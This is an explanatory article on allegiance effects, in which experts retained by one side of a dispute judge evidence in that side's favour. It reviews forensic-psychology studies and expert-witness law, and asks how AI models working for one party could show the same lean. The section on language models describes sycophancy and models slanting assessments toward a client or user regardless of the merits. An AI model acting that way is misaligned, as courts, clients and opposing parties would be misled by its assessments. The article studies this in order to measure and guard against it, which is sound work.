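# Allegiance effects when AI systems act for one party in a dispute

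## What an allegiance effect is and where AI enters a dispute

An allegiance effect occurs when assessors judge the same evidence differently because they work for different parties. Most of the research on it concerns expert witnesses, such as the doctors, psychologists, engineers and accountants whom the two sides in a lawsuit hire for their opinions on technical questions. Forensic psychologists, who examine people for the courts, call it "adversarial allegiance". Lawyers have begun to give parts of the same work to AI systems, which, like hired experts, usually work for one side.

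### Who does what in a dispute

The effect matters most under adversarial procedure, the system used in common-law countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. Two opposing parties build and present their own cases, and a neutral judge or jury chooses between them. The judge manages the contest but does not investigate the facts, as Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) explains. In the inquisitorial systems of France, Italy and much of Latin America, the judge leads the inquiry and questions the witnesses. Most countries mix the two models. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), who study the effect in Germany in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe it as prominent in adversarial systems but not exclusive to them.

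Denning's scales work only if the judge knows which side, if any, each person is on. An advocate is openly partial. The North Carolina State Bar, which regulates lawyers in that US state, describes an advocate as someone who "zealously asserts the client's position" under the rules of the system. The same lawyer may also negotiate for the client, seeking an advantageous result while dealing honestly with the other side, or advise the client on their rights and obligations and what these mean in practice.

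Advising calls for a different sort of loyalty from advocacy. A client deciding whether to settle needs to be told if the case is weak, so an adviser who overstates the client's chances harms the client.

One party chooses and pays an expert witness, but the expert's opinion is for the court, and under the law it should be the same whoever is paying. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) distinguishes this role from that of an expert adviser, whom a party consults privately without planning to use the advice as evidence. An adviser can later become a witness, and the guidance applies from that point on. The decision-maker (a judge, a jury or an arbitrator) works for neither side.

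Favouring one party is the purpose of a closing speech but a fault in an expert's report. Anyone who claims that an AI system is "biased towards its client" therefore has to establish first which of these jobs it was doing.

### The definition

Write J(x, A) for the judgement that an assessor gives on evidence x when working for side A, and J(x, B) for the judgement the same assessor gives on the same evidence when working for side B. The allegiance effect is the difference:

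$$\Delta(x) = J(x, A) - J(x, B)$$

The definition holds everything except the employer fixed. It is counterfactual because the assessor in a real case works for only one side, so the other term describes something that never happened. The English guidance uses the same idea to test independence, asking whether the expert's opinion would stay the same if identical instructions had come from a different party. In the notation above, Δ is zero for an independent expert.

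The subtraction does not show who is right. *Innovative Referral Strategies*, from the University of Virginia institute that did much of the early research (the ILPPP), defines adversarial allegiance a little differently, as opinions that drift towards the retaining party "more than case details warrant". That definition is closer to what people care about, but applying it, unlike measuring Δ, requires knowing what the details warrant, which is usually what the parties are disputing.

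Δ also doesn't show which employer moved the judgement. An expert might score a file as a neutral would when the defence is paying, and differently only when the prosecution is. Testing for this requires a third condition in which the assessor works for neither side. Otzipka and Volbert included one by telling some participants that the court had retained them. They also measured both a credibility rating and the balance of evidence that participants chose to emphasise. J can therefore be the choice of facts that a report emphasises, as well as a single number.

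### One injury file, two reports

Suppose a warehouse worker hurts her back and claims against her employer's insurer. The dispute is over how much of her capacity for work she has lost for good, on a scale from 0 to 100. Dr Adler, for the claimant, puts it at 40. Dr Brandt, for the insurer, puts it at 20. They read the same file. (The doctors and the numbers are invented.)

At least four different histories could lie behind those two reports.

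The doctors may honestly disagree. Back injuries are hard to assess, and Adler may judge such files more severely than Brandt, with each writing the same number whoever hired them. In that case, each party hired the doctor it did by chance.

Alternatively, the difference may be a selection effect, in which the parties hired experts who already favoured their side. *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* (Bernstein, 2007) describes how attorneys "shop" for experts from a large pool of qualified people. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) adds that experts may sort themselves by accepting work only from the side they already favour, and that lawyers may call only the experts whose findings help their case.

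Deliberate partisanship is the popular image of the expert witness as a "hired gun". In this case, both doctors privately think the answer is 30, but each reports the number their client would like.

In the remaining history, both doctors would have said 30 if nobody had hired them, but their judgement moved after they joined a side, and both now sincerely believe the figure they signed. This unintentional shift is drift, and most psychologists in the field are looking for it. In a 2016 article quoted in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter explain that researchers focus on drift because professional codes already forbid deliberate slanting, and cross-examination and opposing experts should keep it down.

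| History | Adler for claimant (seen) | Adler for insurer (unseen) | Brandt for claimant (unseen) | Brandt for insurer (seen) | What else is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | The parties chose without knowing the doctors' leanings |
| Selection | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | Each party chose the doctor who suited it |
| Deliberate partisanship | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | Both doctors privately think 30 |
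| Drift | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | Both doctors believe what they wrote |

The court sees only the first and last columns of numbers, which are identical in every row, so it cannot tell the histories apart from the two reports. If it could see the other columns, it could distinguish the rows where Δ is zero from the rows where it is 20. It would still need evidence about how the parties chose their doctors to distinguish selection from honest disagreement, and evidence about what the doctors privately think to distinguish drift from deliberate partisanship.

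Cross-examination offers limited protection against allegiance effects. In *The Unfinished Daubert Revolution*, Bernstein (2009) considers experts whose opinions rest on experience and training, with no objective basis that an outsider could check. Because parties hire only the experts who agree with them, he argues, the reliability of such testimony in any one case is "completely opaque", and questioning is unlikely to expose a flaw unless the expert is lying. Cross-examination may therefore catch a hired gun, but it is less likely to catch doctors whose opinions have drifted toward the side that hired them, because they believe what they say and will appear sincere.

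The histories can also combine. Suppose Adler would score the file at 35 for a neutral and Brandt at 25, and each moves five points towards whoever is paying. The reports still come out at 40 and 20, but half of the gap now comes from the choice of doctors and half from drift, and Δ is 10 for each doctor. Neal raises the possibility that this happens in real cases, where a party hires an expert who already leans its way and its lawyer's theory of the case then pushes the expert further.

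Collecting more real cases cannot by itself separate allegiance from selection. If claimants' experts score higher than insurers' experts across a thousand files, chance disagreement is an unlikely explanation, but either selection or allegiance could produce the pattern. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) write in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that which of the two is responsible is a question that "can only be answered by a true experiment". Such an experiment assigns each expert to a side at random, as Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues did in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). Random assignment breaks the link between an expert's prior views and the expert's client, but it yields an average over many experts. Dr Adler cannot forget the file and assess it afresh for the insurer, so even a perfect experiment on her profession would not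 show whether allegiance affected her opinion in this case.

### Language models, role instructions and sycophancy

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Developers then train it further to give useful answers, which produces systems such as ChatGPT or Claude. The only information a fresh copy of the model has about a particular dispute comes from its general training and the text somebody supplies.

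Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that nobody can establish bias in a person from a single decision, but that researchers can run a model again with only the potentially biasing information changed. For the injury file, a side-swap test would give the same records to two fresh copies of the model, one working for the claimant and the other for the insurer. The difference between their answers would be an estimate of Δ for this case. Researchers can't make the same estimate for Dr Adler because they only ever have an answer given for one side.

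Models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so one run per side is not enough. Christian and Mazor got round this by recording how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" as its next word, which is steadier than a single reply. A party can also exploit the randomness. It could run the model twenty times on the injury file, get scores between 20 and 40, and keep the run that helps. This is another form of expert-shopping, at almost no cost, and it would make the output partisan even if the model's own Δ were zero.

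A role instruction tells a model whom it represents or what part it plays. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, wrote several for an experiment in which models summarised decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. One told the model that it was a judge "obliged to make an impartial decision". Another told it that it was a defence attorney whose client was in a similar situation to the defendant, and that it should set out the arguments supporting the client and refute likely counterarguments. A baseline prompt asked only for a summary.

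When a model under the defence instruction writes a one-sided summary, it is following that instruction, so the result can hardly be called drift. A closer parallel to Dr Adler is a model that is told only who its client is, is asked for an honest assessment, and still slants it towards the client. Cho and colleagues also worry about a model that has no role instruction but infers from earlier conversation that its user is, say, a prosecutor, and adjusts its answers without saying so.

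Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or favour its user regardless of the merits. Christian and Mazor treat it as a user-serving counterpart of the self-serving bias that leads people to give their own interests extra weight when they judge what is fair. Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes one that bears directly on disputes, "moral sycophancy", which means affirming the user's side of a moral conflict whichever side that is. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares what models tell a user with how they evaluate the same material independently, a method related to the side-swap test.

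Sycophancy and allegiance are easy to confuse because a party's lawyer is often both the AI's user and its client. But they can favour different people. If an insurer puts a chatbot on its claims page and an injured worker uses it, sycophancy would lead the chatbot to favour the worker, while the insurer's role instruction would lead it to favour the insurer. Evidence that models flatter their users is therefore not enough to predict what this chatbot will do.

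### Where a party's AI comes in

A party can bring a model into a dispute at five or more points, ranging roughly from the lawyer's preparation to witness testimony.

- It can summarise the file. Cho and colleagues call summarisation a core feature of many of the AI applications that courts and law firms are adopting, for reviewing earlier decisions, drafting briefs and communicating with clients. A reader who relies on the summary has no easy way to notice a missing fact.
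- It can advise the client on the strength of the case or the value of an offer. Here a lean towards the client hurts the client first.
- It can negotiate, drafting offers for a lawyer to send or exchanging them with the other side directly.
- It can do the analysis behind an expert's report, for instance by scoring the medical records that Dr Adler then relies on. The opinion could then tilt with no lean in Adler at all.
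- Its output can go before the court as evidence in its own right, with no human expert standing behind the judgement.

Work produced for one of these uses can also be reused for another. A lawyer might properly ask for a summary that presents the claimant's case as favorably as possible, and later send it to Adler as background. The summary may not show that it was written as advocacy.

The argument for applying the law's experience with experts to AI models has four steps. First, experts lean towards the side that retains them, and do so because it retained them. Second, models working for a party also lean towards that party. Third, the causes are similar enough that what people have learned about experts applies to models. Fourth, the safeguards that courts use on experts would therefore work on models.

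The second step could hold even if the third fails, because models could lean toward their client for reasons unrelated to fees, team spirit or reputation. Some safeguards might still work in that case. Blinding, which means withholding the client's identity, should work whatever the cause of the lean, as long as the assessor cannot guess the client from the file. A sworn declaration of independence is more likely to fail, because it depends on the signatory having something to lose.

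## What studies of retained experts have found

The claim that being hired by one side makes experts lean towards it rests mostly on research into one unusual kind of American court hearing. Some US states can keep a sex offender in a secure hospital after his prison sentence ends if a court decides that he is likely to offend again. Twenty states had such laws at the time of the main experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. These hearings depend heavily on psychologists' predictions. Each side often brings its own psychologist, and both may fill in the same standard checklist about the same man, so researchers can subtract one score from the other.

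### Opposing experts in real cases

Evaluators usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). The evaluator reads the person's records, interviews them and rates 20 characteristics, such as lack of remorse, at 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 or more as indicating psychopathy. Scoring is fairly reliable when nobody has a stake in the result. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in research settings, two experts who score the same person are within two points of each other 92% of the time.

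Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues reviewed all 43 commitment trials that Texas had held since its commitment law came in, and published the results in 2008. In 23 of the trials, both sides' experts had reported a PCL-R score. The state's experts averaged 25.9 and the defence's experts 18.0, an effect size of 1.03. The same figure appears in Short (2024), *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, a master's thesis from Memorial University of Newfoundland. In 14 of the 23 trials, the state's expert scored the man more than six points higher than the defence's expert did, and no trial had a gap that big in the other direction. In eight trials the two scores fell on opposite sides of 30, always with the state's expert above the line.

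The researchers tested other explanations for the gap. In 19 of the other trials, the defence's expert had reported no PCL-R score, perhaps because they agreed with the state expert's score. When the researchers assumed that the two experts' scores were identical in those trials, the effect size fell to 0.58, which is still moderate. The pattern also did not seem to depend on the one or two psychologists who appeared most often.

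Selection remains a possible explanation, though, because the trial records don't include psychologists whom a defence lawyer consulted and dropped. Only two of the eleven psychologists had worked for both sides, once each, so it was hardly possible to compare the same psychologist's work for each side. The jobs also differed somewhat, because the state agency commissioned evaluations to screen prisoners before anyone decided to go to trial, whereas the defence hired experts for the trial itself.

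Otzipka and Volbert cite two Canadian studies that found a similar pattern in PCL-R scores from experts for the Crown (the prosecution), the defence and the court. Adams and Jung (2020), whose work Short summarises, collected 261 Canadian sentencing decisions in sexual assault cases. They compared the experts' scores on another risk scale, the Static-99R, with scores they calculated themselves. Prosecution experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers did, and defence experts lower ones. However, there were too few defence experts to support a conclusion about them.

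The researchers' own scores serve as a neutral benchmark, and comparing the experts' scores with them can suggest which side's experts deviate. This comparison doesn't show whether a prosecution expert who gives high scores already did so before the Crown contacted them.

Experts also disagree for reasons unrelated to which side hired them. In one type of evaluation in Hawaii, the court appoints all three evaluators, so Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini (2013), in *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, consider allegiance an unlikely cause of any disagreement among them. Murrie and Boccaccini describe strong signs of ordinary differences between individual evaluators in assessments of sanity, fitness for trial, psychopathy and risk. A count of how often opposing experts disagree will therefore overstate allegiance. The Texas scores raised suspicion of allegiance because of the direction in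 which they differed.

### The 2013 experiment

To assign experts to sides at random, Murrie, Boccaccini, Lucy Guarnera and Katrina Rufino used an elaborate deception, which they reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*

Murrie's institute at the University of Virginia emailed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists around the country and offered free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99R, with professional education credits. In exchange, the recruits would return a few weeks later to score case files at $100 each for an out-of-state justice agency, which did not actually exist. The recruits did receive the training, which lasted two days.

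Accounts of the experiment give three different numbers of participants because the number fell at each stage. The training drew 118 experts from 15 states. Three weeks later, 108 of them returned to score files, the number given in the paper's abstract. According to Arbiyah and colleagues' *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023), the analysis covered 99, with 50 on the prosecution side and 49 on the defence side. Four of the missing nine had guessed that the consultation was fake. It is unclear why the other five were not included.

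On the scoring day, each expert met for about fifteen minutes with a retired lawyer who had become a professor. He told a randomly chosen half of the experts that he worked for a prosecution unit, and the other half that he worked for a public defender. His remarks were slightly slanted, as a lawyer's might be in a real case. In the defence version, for example, he might mention that the data don't show every sex offender to be a high risk. Before leaving, he also hinted at more paid work to come.

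The files came from real past cases, with identifying details removed, and included arrest documents, victim and witness statements, sentencing papers, prison disciplinary records and earlier psychological evaluations. The PCL-R normally needs an interview, so the researchers wrote an interview transcript for each man based on his records. Everyone therefore worked from the same transcripts, whereas in Texas each psychologist had conducted a separate interview.

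All the experts scored the same three main files. According to Pacific Standard, some also scored a fourth, about a man with very few psychopathic traits. The team included it to see whether the allegiance effect would shrink when a score was already near the bottom of the scale, and to an extent it did. In other accounts every expert scored four files, but the team's report to its funder, reproduced on Grantome, gives the number as "up to four".

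The Static-99R is more mechanical than the PCL-R. It predicts sexual reoffending from ten mostly factual items, such as the man's age and number of earlier sexual offences.

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert does | Rates 20 characteristics from records and an interview | Scores ten mostly factual items |
| Average gap, prosecution minus defence | About 3 points on each of the three main files | Smaller, in the same direction |
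| Effect size (d) | 0.55 to 0.85 where significant | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Opposing pairs with a wide gap in the expected direction | 29% | 18 to 20% |

A wide gap here means more than about six points on the PCL-R, which is twice the standard error of measurement. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a single score.

Short describes the Static-99R differences as not statistically significant, while a blog account of the study, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), reports a significant difference on one of the four files. This disagreement matters little, because an effect of 0.42 between groups of 50 and 49 has a p-value of about 0.04, almost exactly at the conventional cut-off. The significance of the PCL-R differences is not in doubt, and the largest, 0.85, counts as a large effect.

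A random draw put each expert on a side, so lawyers' choices cannot have produced the gap. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders didn't predict it. The experiment therefore rules out, as complete explanations, the two histories in the injury-file example where Δ is zero. It does not distinguish between the other two, because some of these experts may have shaded their scores on purpose, with the promised future work in mind.

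Murrie told PBS that he believes the bias is unconscious. When his team surveyed the participants afterwards, the participants agreed that allegiance was a problem in the field, but most thought themselves fairly free of it. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. This is what one would expect if the experts had favored the side that retained them without noticing, but it's fairly weak evidence, because someone who had slanted a score deliberately would probably have given the same answers.

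The design also had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's experts moved.

### Subjective measures and ambiguous evidence

The contrast between the two instruments is the main evidence that allegiance affects subjective measures more. The same experts used both instruments on the same files, on the same day and for the same supposed client, but scores from opposing sides differed more on the PCL-R, the checklist that requires more judgement. Palo Alto University notes that the PCL-R relies on clinical inference. Even without opposing sides, raters agree less on its interpersonal and emotional items than on its behavioural ones, which they can check against records. However, the comparison covers only two instruments. The researchers also worried that allegiance would have a larger effect in procedures with no scoring rules, which is reasonable, but they did not test this.

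Experts who follow a rigid scoring rule still have to use judgement when they interpret the score. To explain to a court what a Static-99R score means, an expert must choose a group of past offenders for comparison and a period over which to count reoffending. A survey of evaluators summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that those who work for the defence favoured five-year reoffending rates from routine samples, and liked to report the uncertainty around them. Those who work for the prosecution favoured ten-year rates from high-risk samples. Two experts could therefore agree on every item and still give the jury quite different impressions. The evaluators surveyed had already settled on a side, so selection may explain some or all of the difference.

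Ambiguous evidence may matter as much as an instrument that leaves room for judgment. McAuliff and Arter tested this in 2016 with a national sample of 100 experts on witness suggestibility, the study of how questioning can distort what a witness reports. Each expert read a police interview with a five-year-old girl, the alleged victim of sexual abuse. The researchers independently varied whether the prosecution or the defence had retained the expert and whether the interviewer's questions were highly suggestive.

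The researchers then asked the experts what they would testify about. Overall, the experts focused more on weaknesses in the interview and in the child's memory, which helps the defence. They leaned towards the side that had retained them only when the interview was low in suggestibility. In that case, prosecution experts focused on points in the prosecution's favour, while defence experts still looked for faults. When the interview was highly suggestive, both groups focused on its flaws. Raters who didn't know which side had retained each expert saw the same pattern in the answers. Short gives an effect size of 0.84 for the difference between the two groups in the share of statements that favoured the prosecution.

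The allegiance effect appeared when the evidence was *not* blatantly flawed. The title of Palo Alto University's summary reverses this finding by linking allegiance to flawed evidence.

The experts' planned testimony favoured the side that had retained them, but their ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality depended on the interview and not on who had retained them. Otzipka and Volbert later found a similar pattern. Their participants' credibility ratings did not differ by side, but the participants emphasised evidence that favoured their own side. A researcher who recorded only the ratings in either study would have found no allegiance effect, although a court would have heard slanted testimony.

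McAuliff and Arter's experts were also more willing to testify when the evidence suited their side, which meant a sound interview for the prosecution's experts and a suggestive one for the defence's. This makes drift and selection a little harder to tell apart, because even experts who honestly turn down weak cases leave the court with a one-sided set of witnesses.

### Other fields and other samples

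Outside forensic psychology, a much larger experiment found a much smaller effect. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, analysed answers from 580 people whom they had recruited through scientific societies. More than half had served as expert witnesses. They read about a theft in which facial-recognition software had placed the defendant in a stairwell. Ten per cent of the people in the building had used the stairwell. The software correctly flagged 99% of those people, and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. The participants had to estimate the probability that the defendant really had been there. This question has a right answer, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

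$$P = \frac{0.10 \times 0.99}{0.10 \times 0.99 + 0.90 \times 0.11} = \frac{0.099}{0.198} = 0.5$$

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that the prosecution had retained them, told another that the defence had, and did not tell the third who had. Of those who answered without help, 88% gave the wrong answer. The prosecution's scientists were on average 3.7 percentage points further from the right answer than the defence's. The overall effect of party was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the evidence for it was weaker still (p = 0.15) after the researchers removed people who seemed to have misread the question.

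The experiment provides only weak evidence for or against allegiance among experts who work with numbers. The researchers measured how far each answer was from 50%, but not in which direction. An answer of 10% helps the defence and an answer of 90% helps the prosecution, but both count as an error of 40 points. If the two groups had leaned equally in opposite directions, their average errors could have been the same. The participants also knew that they were filling in an online questionnaire, and nobody from their side spoke to them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that real cases may bring stronger cues, such as coaching by lawyers and large fees.

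The review also covers work on radiologists and fingerprint examiners. Doctors hired by claimants' lawyers to read chest X-rays reported signs of asbestos exposure far more often than radiologists who read the same X-rays without knowing about the lawsuit. This field comparison has the same weakness as the Texas one.

The fingerprint research comes closer to observing the missing half of Δ, because it tested the same people on the same evidence twice. British researchers took pairs of prints that working examiners had matched in the past and gave them back to the same examiners, who didn't realise they had seen them before. This time someone suggested that the match was a known mistake, and most of the examiners changed their answer, even though the suggestion was irrelevant to the evidence. Such a test is hard to run with psychologists who work from long case files. No party had hired these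 examiners, though, and they were responding only to a hint about the right answer, which is one part of what a retaining lawyer supplies.

Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) group many findings of this kind under the name "forensic confirmation bias", in which a confession or other background information influences how an expert interprets physical evidence. In UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, Murrie compared his results with evidence of bias in DNA and fingerprint analysis. The comparison makes an allegiance effect plausible in the laboratory sciences but does not measure it there. None of this research assigned valuers, accountants or structural engineers to a side, so applying the allegiance effect to them is still an extrapolation.

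Much of the remaining evidence comes from students. In an older study that Wong and colleagues describe, trainee clinical psychologists were more likely to recommend a guilty verdict when they worked for the prosecution, and an insanity verdict when they worked for the defence. More recently, for her thesis, Short gave 82 undergraduates the transcript of a police interrogation that used pressure tactics and ended in a confession. One group read only the transcript. The other two also read emails between a lawyer for one side and a psychologist, and then the psychologist's report, which concluded either that the confession was voluntary or that the police had coerced it.

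On a scale from 0 to 100, the defence group rated the suspect's likelihood of guilt at 44 on average, the prosecution group at 66 and the transcript-only group at 65, so nearly all of the difference came from the defence side. The effect sizes between the defence and prosecution groups were large, at 0.85 for guilt and 1.07 for the fairness of the interrogation. The difference among the groups narrowly missed significance on whether the confession was voluntary, which was the question the psychologist had addressed.

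These students joined a side, but they also read an expert's report with a definite conclusion, which presumably influenced them. The experiment therefore can't separate loyalty to a side from ordinary persuasion by the only expert they heard from. Short herself describes the participants as potential jurors, and her results are better evidence of how a slanted report affects its readers than of how a report comes to be slanted.

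The one-sided result may reflect which party the evidence already favoured. In an older role-play that Wong and colleagues review, undergraduates watched a staged fight and then spoke to a lawyer. Those who spoke to the defence's lawyer distorted their accounts in his favour, while those who spoke to the prosecution's lawyer or to a neutral one showed less bias. Perhaps the facts already favoured the prosecution, so its witnesses had little left to exaggerate. A recorded confession would have the same effect in Short's study. McAuliff and Arter's highly suggestive interview, and the man near the bottom of the PCL-R in Murrie's fourth file, may be further examples. If this is right, experts may show no allegiance effect when the evidence already favours their client.

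Some attempts to produce the effect have failed. Arbiyah and colleagues gave 205 law and criminology students a letter from the prosecution, a letter from the defence or no letter, and found no difference in how they assessed an abuse case, although Sauerland and colleagues had found one with similar letters in 2020. The researchers excluded many other students from the online experiment because they could not say afterwards which side had hired them. They also suggest that students in Belgium and the Netherlands, where judges lead the inquiry, may not think of an expert as belonging to a side. A letter is evidently not always enough to produce the effect, whereas the experts in Murrie's study had met a lawyer in person, been paid by him and heard that they might earn more.

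### How large the effect is and how many experts show it

The PCL-R gap was nearly eight points in the Texas trials and about three in the experiment. The experiment shows that drift (or deliberate shading) can happen without selection, but the two settings differ too much to attribute three of the eight points to drift and the other five to selection. As Short points out, experts in real cases have far more contact with the lawyers on their side, and often gather different information depending on who retained them. Experts in the experiment had only fifteen minutes with a stranger, so drift in live cases could well exceed three points. On the other hand, a real witness expects an opposing lawyer to go through the score item by item, which might make some people more careful.

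Claims about how many experts the effect touches are less well supported than claims about its average size. The figure people are most likely to quote is the 29% in the table, which comes from hypothetical pairings. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, and in 29% of the pairs the prosecution's expert scored the man more than six points higher. This is easily misread as meaning that 29% of the experts were biased. UVA Health reported that "most" opposing pairs differed by more than chance would explain, which is hard to reconcile with 29% unless the researchers meant a much smaller gap. The 29% figure is safer to use because it is more specific.

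Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce a gap of this size and direction in fewer than 3% of pairings, which makes 29% look startling. But 3% is probably too low a baseline for these experts. If scores on each side follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the prosecution's average is m points higher, the chance of a gap above six points is

$$P(\text{gap} > 6) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{6 - m}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

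where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An average gap of three points and effect sizes between 0.55 and 0.85 imply a σ of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 points. With m set to 3, the formula gives between 27% and 35%, which fits the 29% that the researchers observed. With m set to zero, so that nobody leans at all, it still gives between 11% and 22%. On this rough reckoning, allegiance accounts for about half of the wide gaps, and the rest come from experts who simply score differently from one another.

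The same average gap between the two sides can come from different patterns of bias. A gap of three points would result if every expert moved 1.5 points towards the client, or if half moved three points and the other half didn't move. Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports Murrie as saying that not every expert showed biased scoring, and the scores from the two sides overlapped widely. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* adds that the result was not due to a few extreme individuals. Neither remark establishes how many experts shifted their scores.

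The evidence shows that some experts lean toward the side that retains them, but not what share do. To estimate that share, researchers would need each expert to score many comparable files, some for the prosecution and some for the defence. When experienced evaluators score psychopathy from a file, working for one side or the other shifts their scores by a moderate to large amount on average. On a more factual scale, the average shift is small and uncertain.

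## The expert witness's legal duty of independence

Judges distrusted hired experts long before psychologists measured allegiance effects. Sir George Jessel, a senior English judge, said in 1873 that "in matters of opinion I very much distrust expert evidence". One of his reasons was that dishonest experts could exaggerate their opinions without risking prosecution for perjury. Lord Collins quoted the remark in the UK Supreme Court's *Jones v Kaney* (2011), which let English clients sue their own experts for negligence.

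Most common-law countries now impose a duty of independence on experts. Their courts largely agree on what the duty requires but disagree about what a judge should do with an expert who breaks it. The US Federal Rules of Evidence contain no such general duty.

### England: the list, the rule and the signature

The best-known statement of the duty comes from a 1993 judgment in an insurance case about a ship, the *Ikarian Reefer*. The trial took 87 days, and Mr Justice Cresswell believed that misunderstandings about the role of experts had helped to lengthen it, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton Company Limited* (2015). He therefore listed experts' duties, although he did not need the list to decide the case. The Court of Appeal later reversed his decision but endorsed the duties. EWI's *The Ikarian Reefer*, a page from the Expert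 Witness Institute, reproduces all seven. In summary, expert witnesses should:

1. produce evidence that is, and appears to be, their own independent work, free from the pressures of the lawsuit
2. give the court objective, unbiased opinions within their expertise, and never act as an advocate
3. state the facts and assumptions behind an opinion, and consider material facts that count against it
4. make clear when a question falls outside their expertise
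5. say when an opinion is only provisional because they lack data, and state any other qualification it needs
6. tell the other side promptly, and the court where appropriate, if they change their mind on a material point
7. give the other side the photographs, calculations, measurements and similar documents to which their evidence refers.

Independence and lack of bias depend partly on the expert's state of mind, which nobody else can inspect. An opponent can more easily check whether a report states its assumptions or deals with contrary facts. The duty to consider contrary facts is especially relevant to the slant McAuliff and Arter found in what experts planned to emphasise. An expert whose opinion is honest can still break this duty by ignoring facts that weaken that opinion.

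Lord Woolf, who reviewed English civil procedure in the 1990s, was also concerned that experts sometimes acted as partisan advocates. His recommendations led to the rules in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*. Rule 35.3 requires experts to help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty "overrides any obligation" to whoever instructs or pays them. Experts still always owe reasonable skill and care to those who instruct them, according to guidance from the Judiciary of England and Wales.

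A practice direction from the Ministry of Justice requires experts to address their reports to the court, not to the client. Where opinions in the field vary, they must summarise the range and give reasons for their own view.

Every report also ends with two statements. In one, experts confirm that they understand their duty to the court and have complied with it. The other is a statement of truth. Berney-Edwards's *Change to the Statement of Truth in Civil Proceedings* reports that its current wording dates from October 2020. Experts confirm that the opinions are their "true and complete professional opinions" and acknowledge that anyone who makes a false statement "without an honest belief in its truth" may face proceedings for contempt of court. The Academy of Experts' *Experts Declaration* offers a longer model with at least thirteen numbered items.

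Because the statement of truth refers to honest belief, signing it offers limited protection against drift. If Dr Adler privately thinks the injured worker has lost 30 points of capacity and writes 40, her statement is false and she risks contempt. But if working for the claimant has moved her sincere view from 30 to 40, she can sign honestly. The statement might still make her reconsider, but the threat of contempt applies only to people who know they are misleading the court.

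The English rules have been stable. Rule 35.3 had the same wording in December 2025 as when the Supreme Court quoted it in 2011, and the practice direction was last updated in October 2023.

### Canada: when a judge may exclude a partisan expert

Canadian judges decide whether to admit expert evidence under a framework from *R v Mohan* (1994). The party offering the expert must show that the evidence is relevant, that the judge or jury needs it, that no other rule excludes it and that the expert is properly qualified. Even then, the judge may exclude the evidence if it would do the trial more harm than good. *Mohan* did not settle where partisanship fits into this framework. Some courts excluded partisan experts, while others admitted them and gave their evidence less weight.

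The Supreme Court of Canada settled the point in *White Burgess*. A company's shareholders had hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton and believed its work revealed failings by the company's previous auditors. They sued the auditors and retained Ms MacMillan, a partner in a different Grant Thornton office, as their expert. The auditors objected that she would have to choose between their work and her own partners' work. The first judge struck out her evidence, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court agreed that her evidence was admissible.

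Justice Cromwell, writing for the court, described the "acid test" of independence as whether the expert's opinion would stay the same regardless of which party had retained them. A judge cannot see the opinion Ms MacMillan would have given if the auditors had retained her, so the court adopted a test that a judge can apply, which requires an expert to be aware of the duty to the court and able and willing to carry it out. An expert who fails this test is not "properly qualified" under *Mohan*.

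This threshold is deliberately low. If nobody objects, the expert's acknowledgement of the duty is generally enough. An opponent who objects must show a realistic concern that the expert is unable or unwilling to comply, and the party offering the expert must then prove otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Justice Cromwell expected exclusion to be "quite rare" and reserved it for very clear cases. Working for the party is usually not enough to exclude an expert. A direct financial interest in the result, a very close family tie or behaving as an advocate is more serious. In earlier cases, Canadian courts excluded one expert who was the defence lawyer's father and another who would receive 40% of his pay only if his side won.

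The appearance of bias is irrelevant to the threshold. Justice Cromwell asked whether a connection actually makes the expert unable or unwilling to be fair, not whether a reasonable observer would suspect it. He noted that one of the parties generally retains, instructs and pays each expert, and thought that these facts alone do not undermine independence. A test of appearances would be hard to limit, since an observer who knew the research on allegiance might reasonably suspect almost every retained expert.

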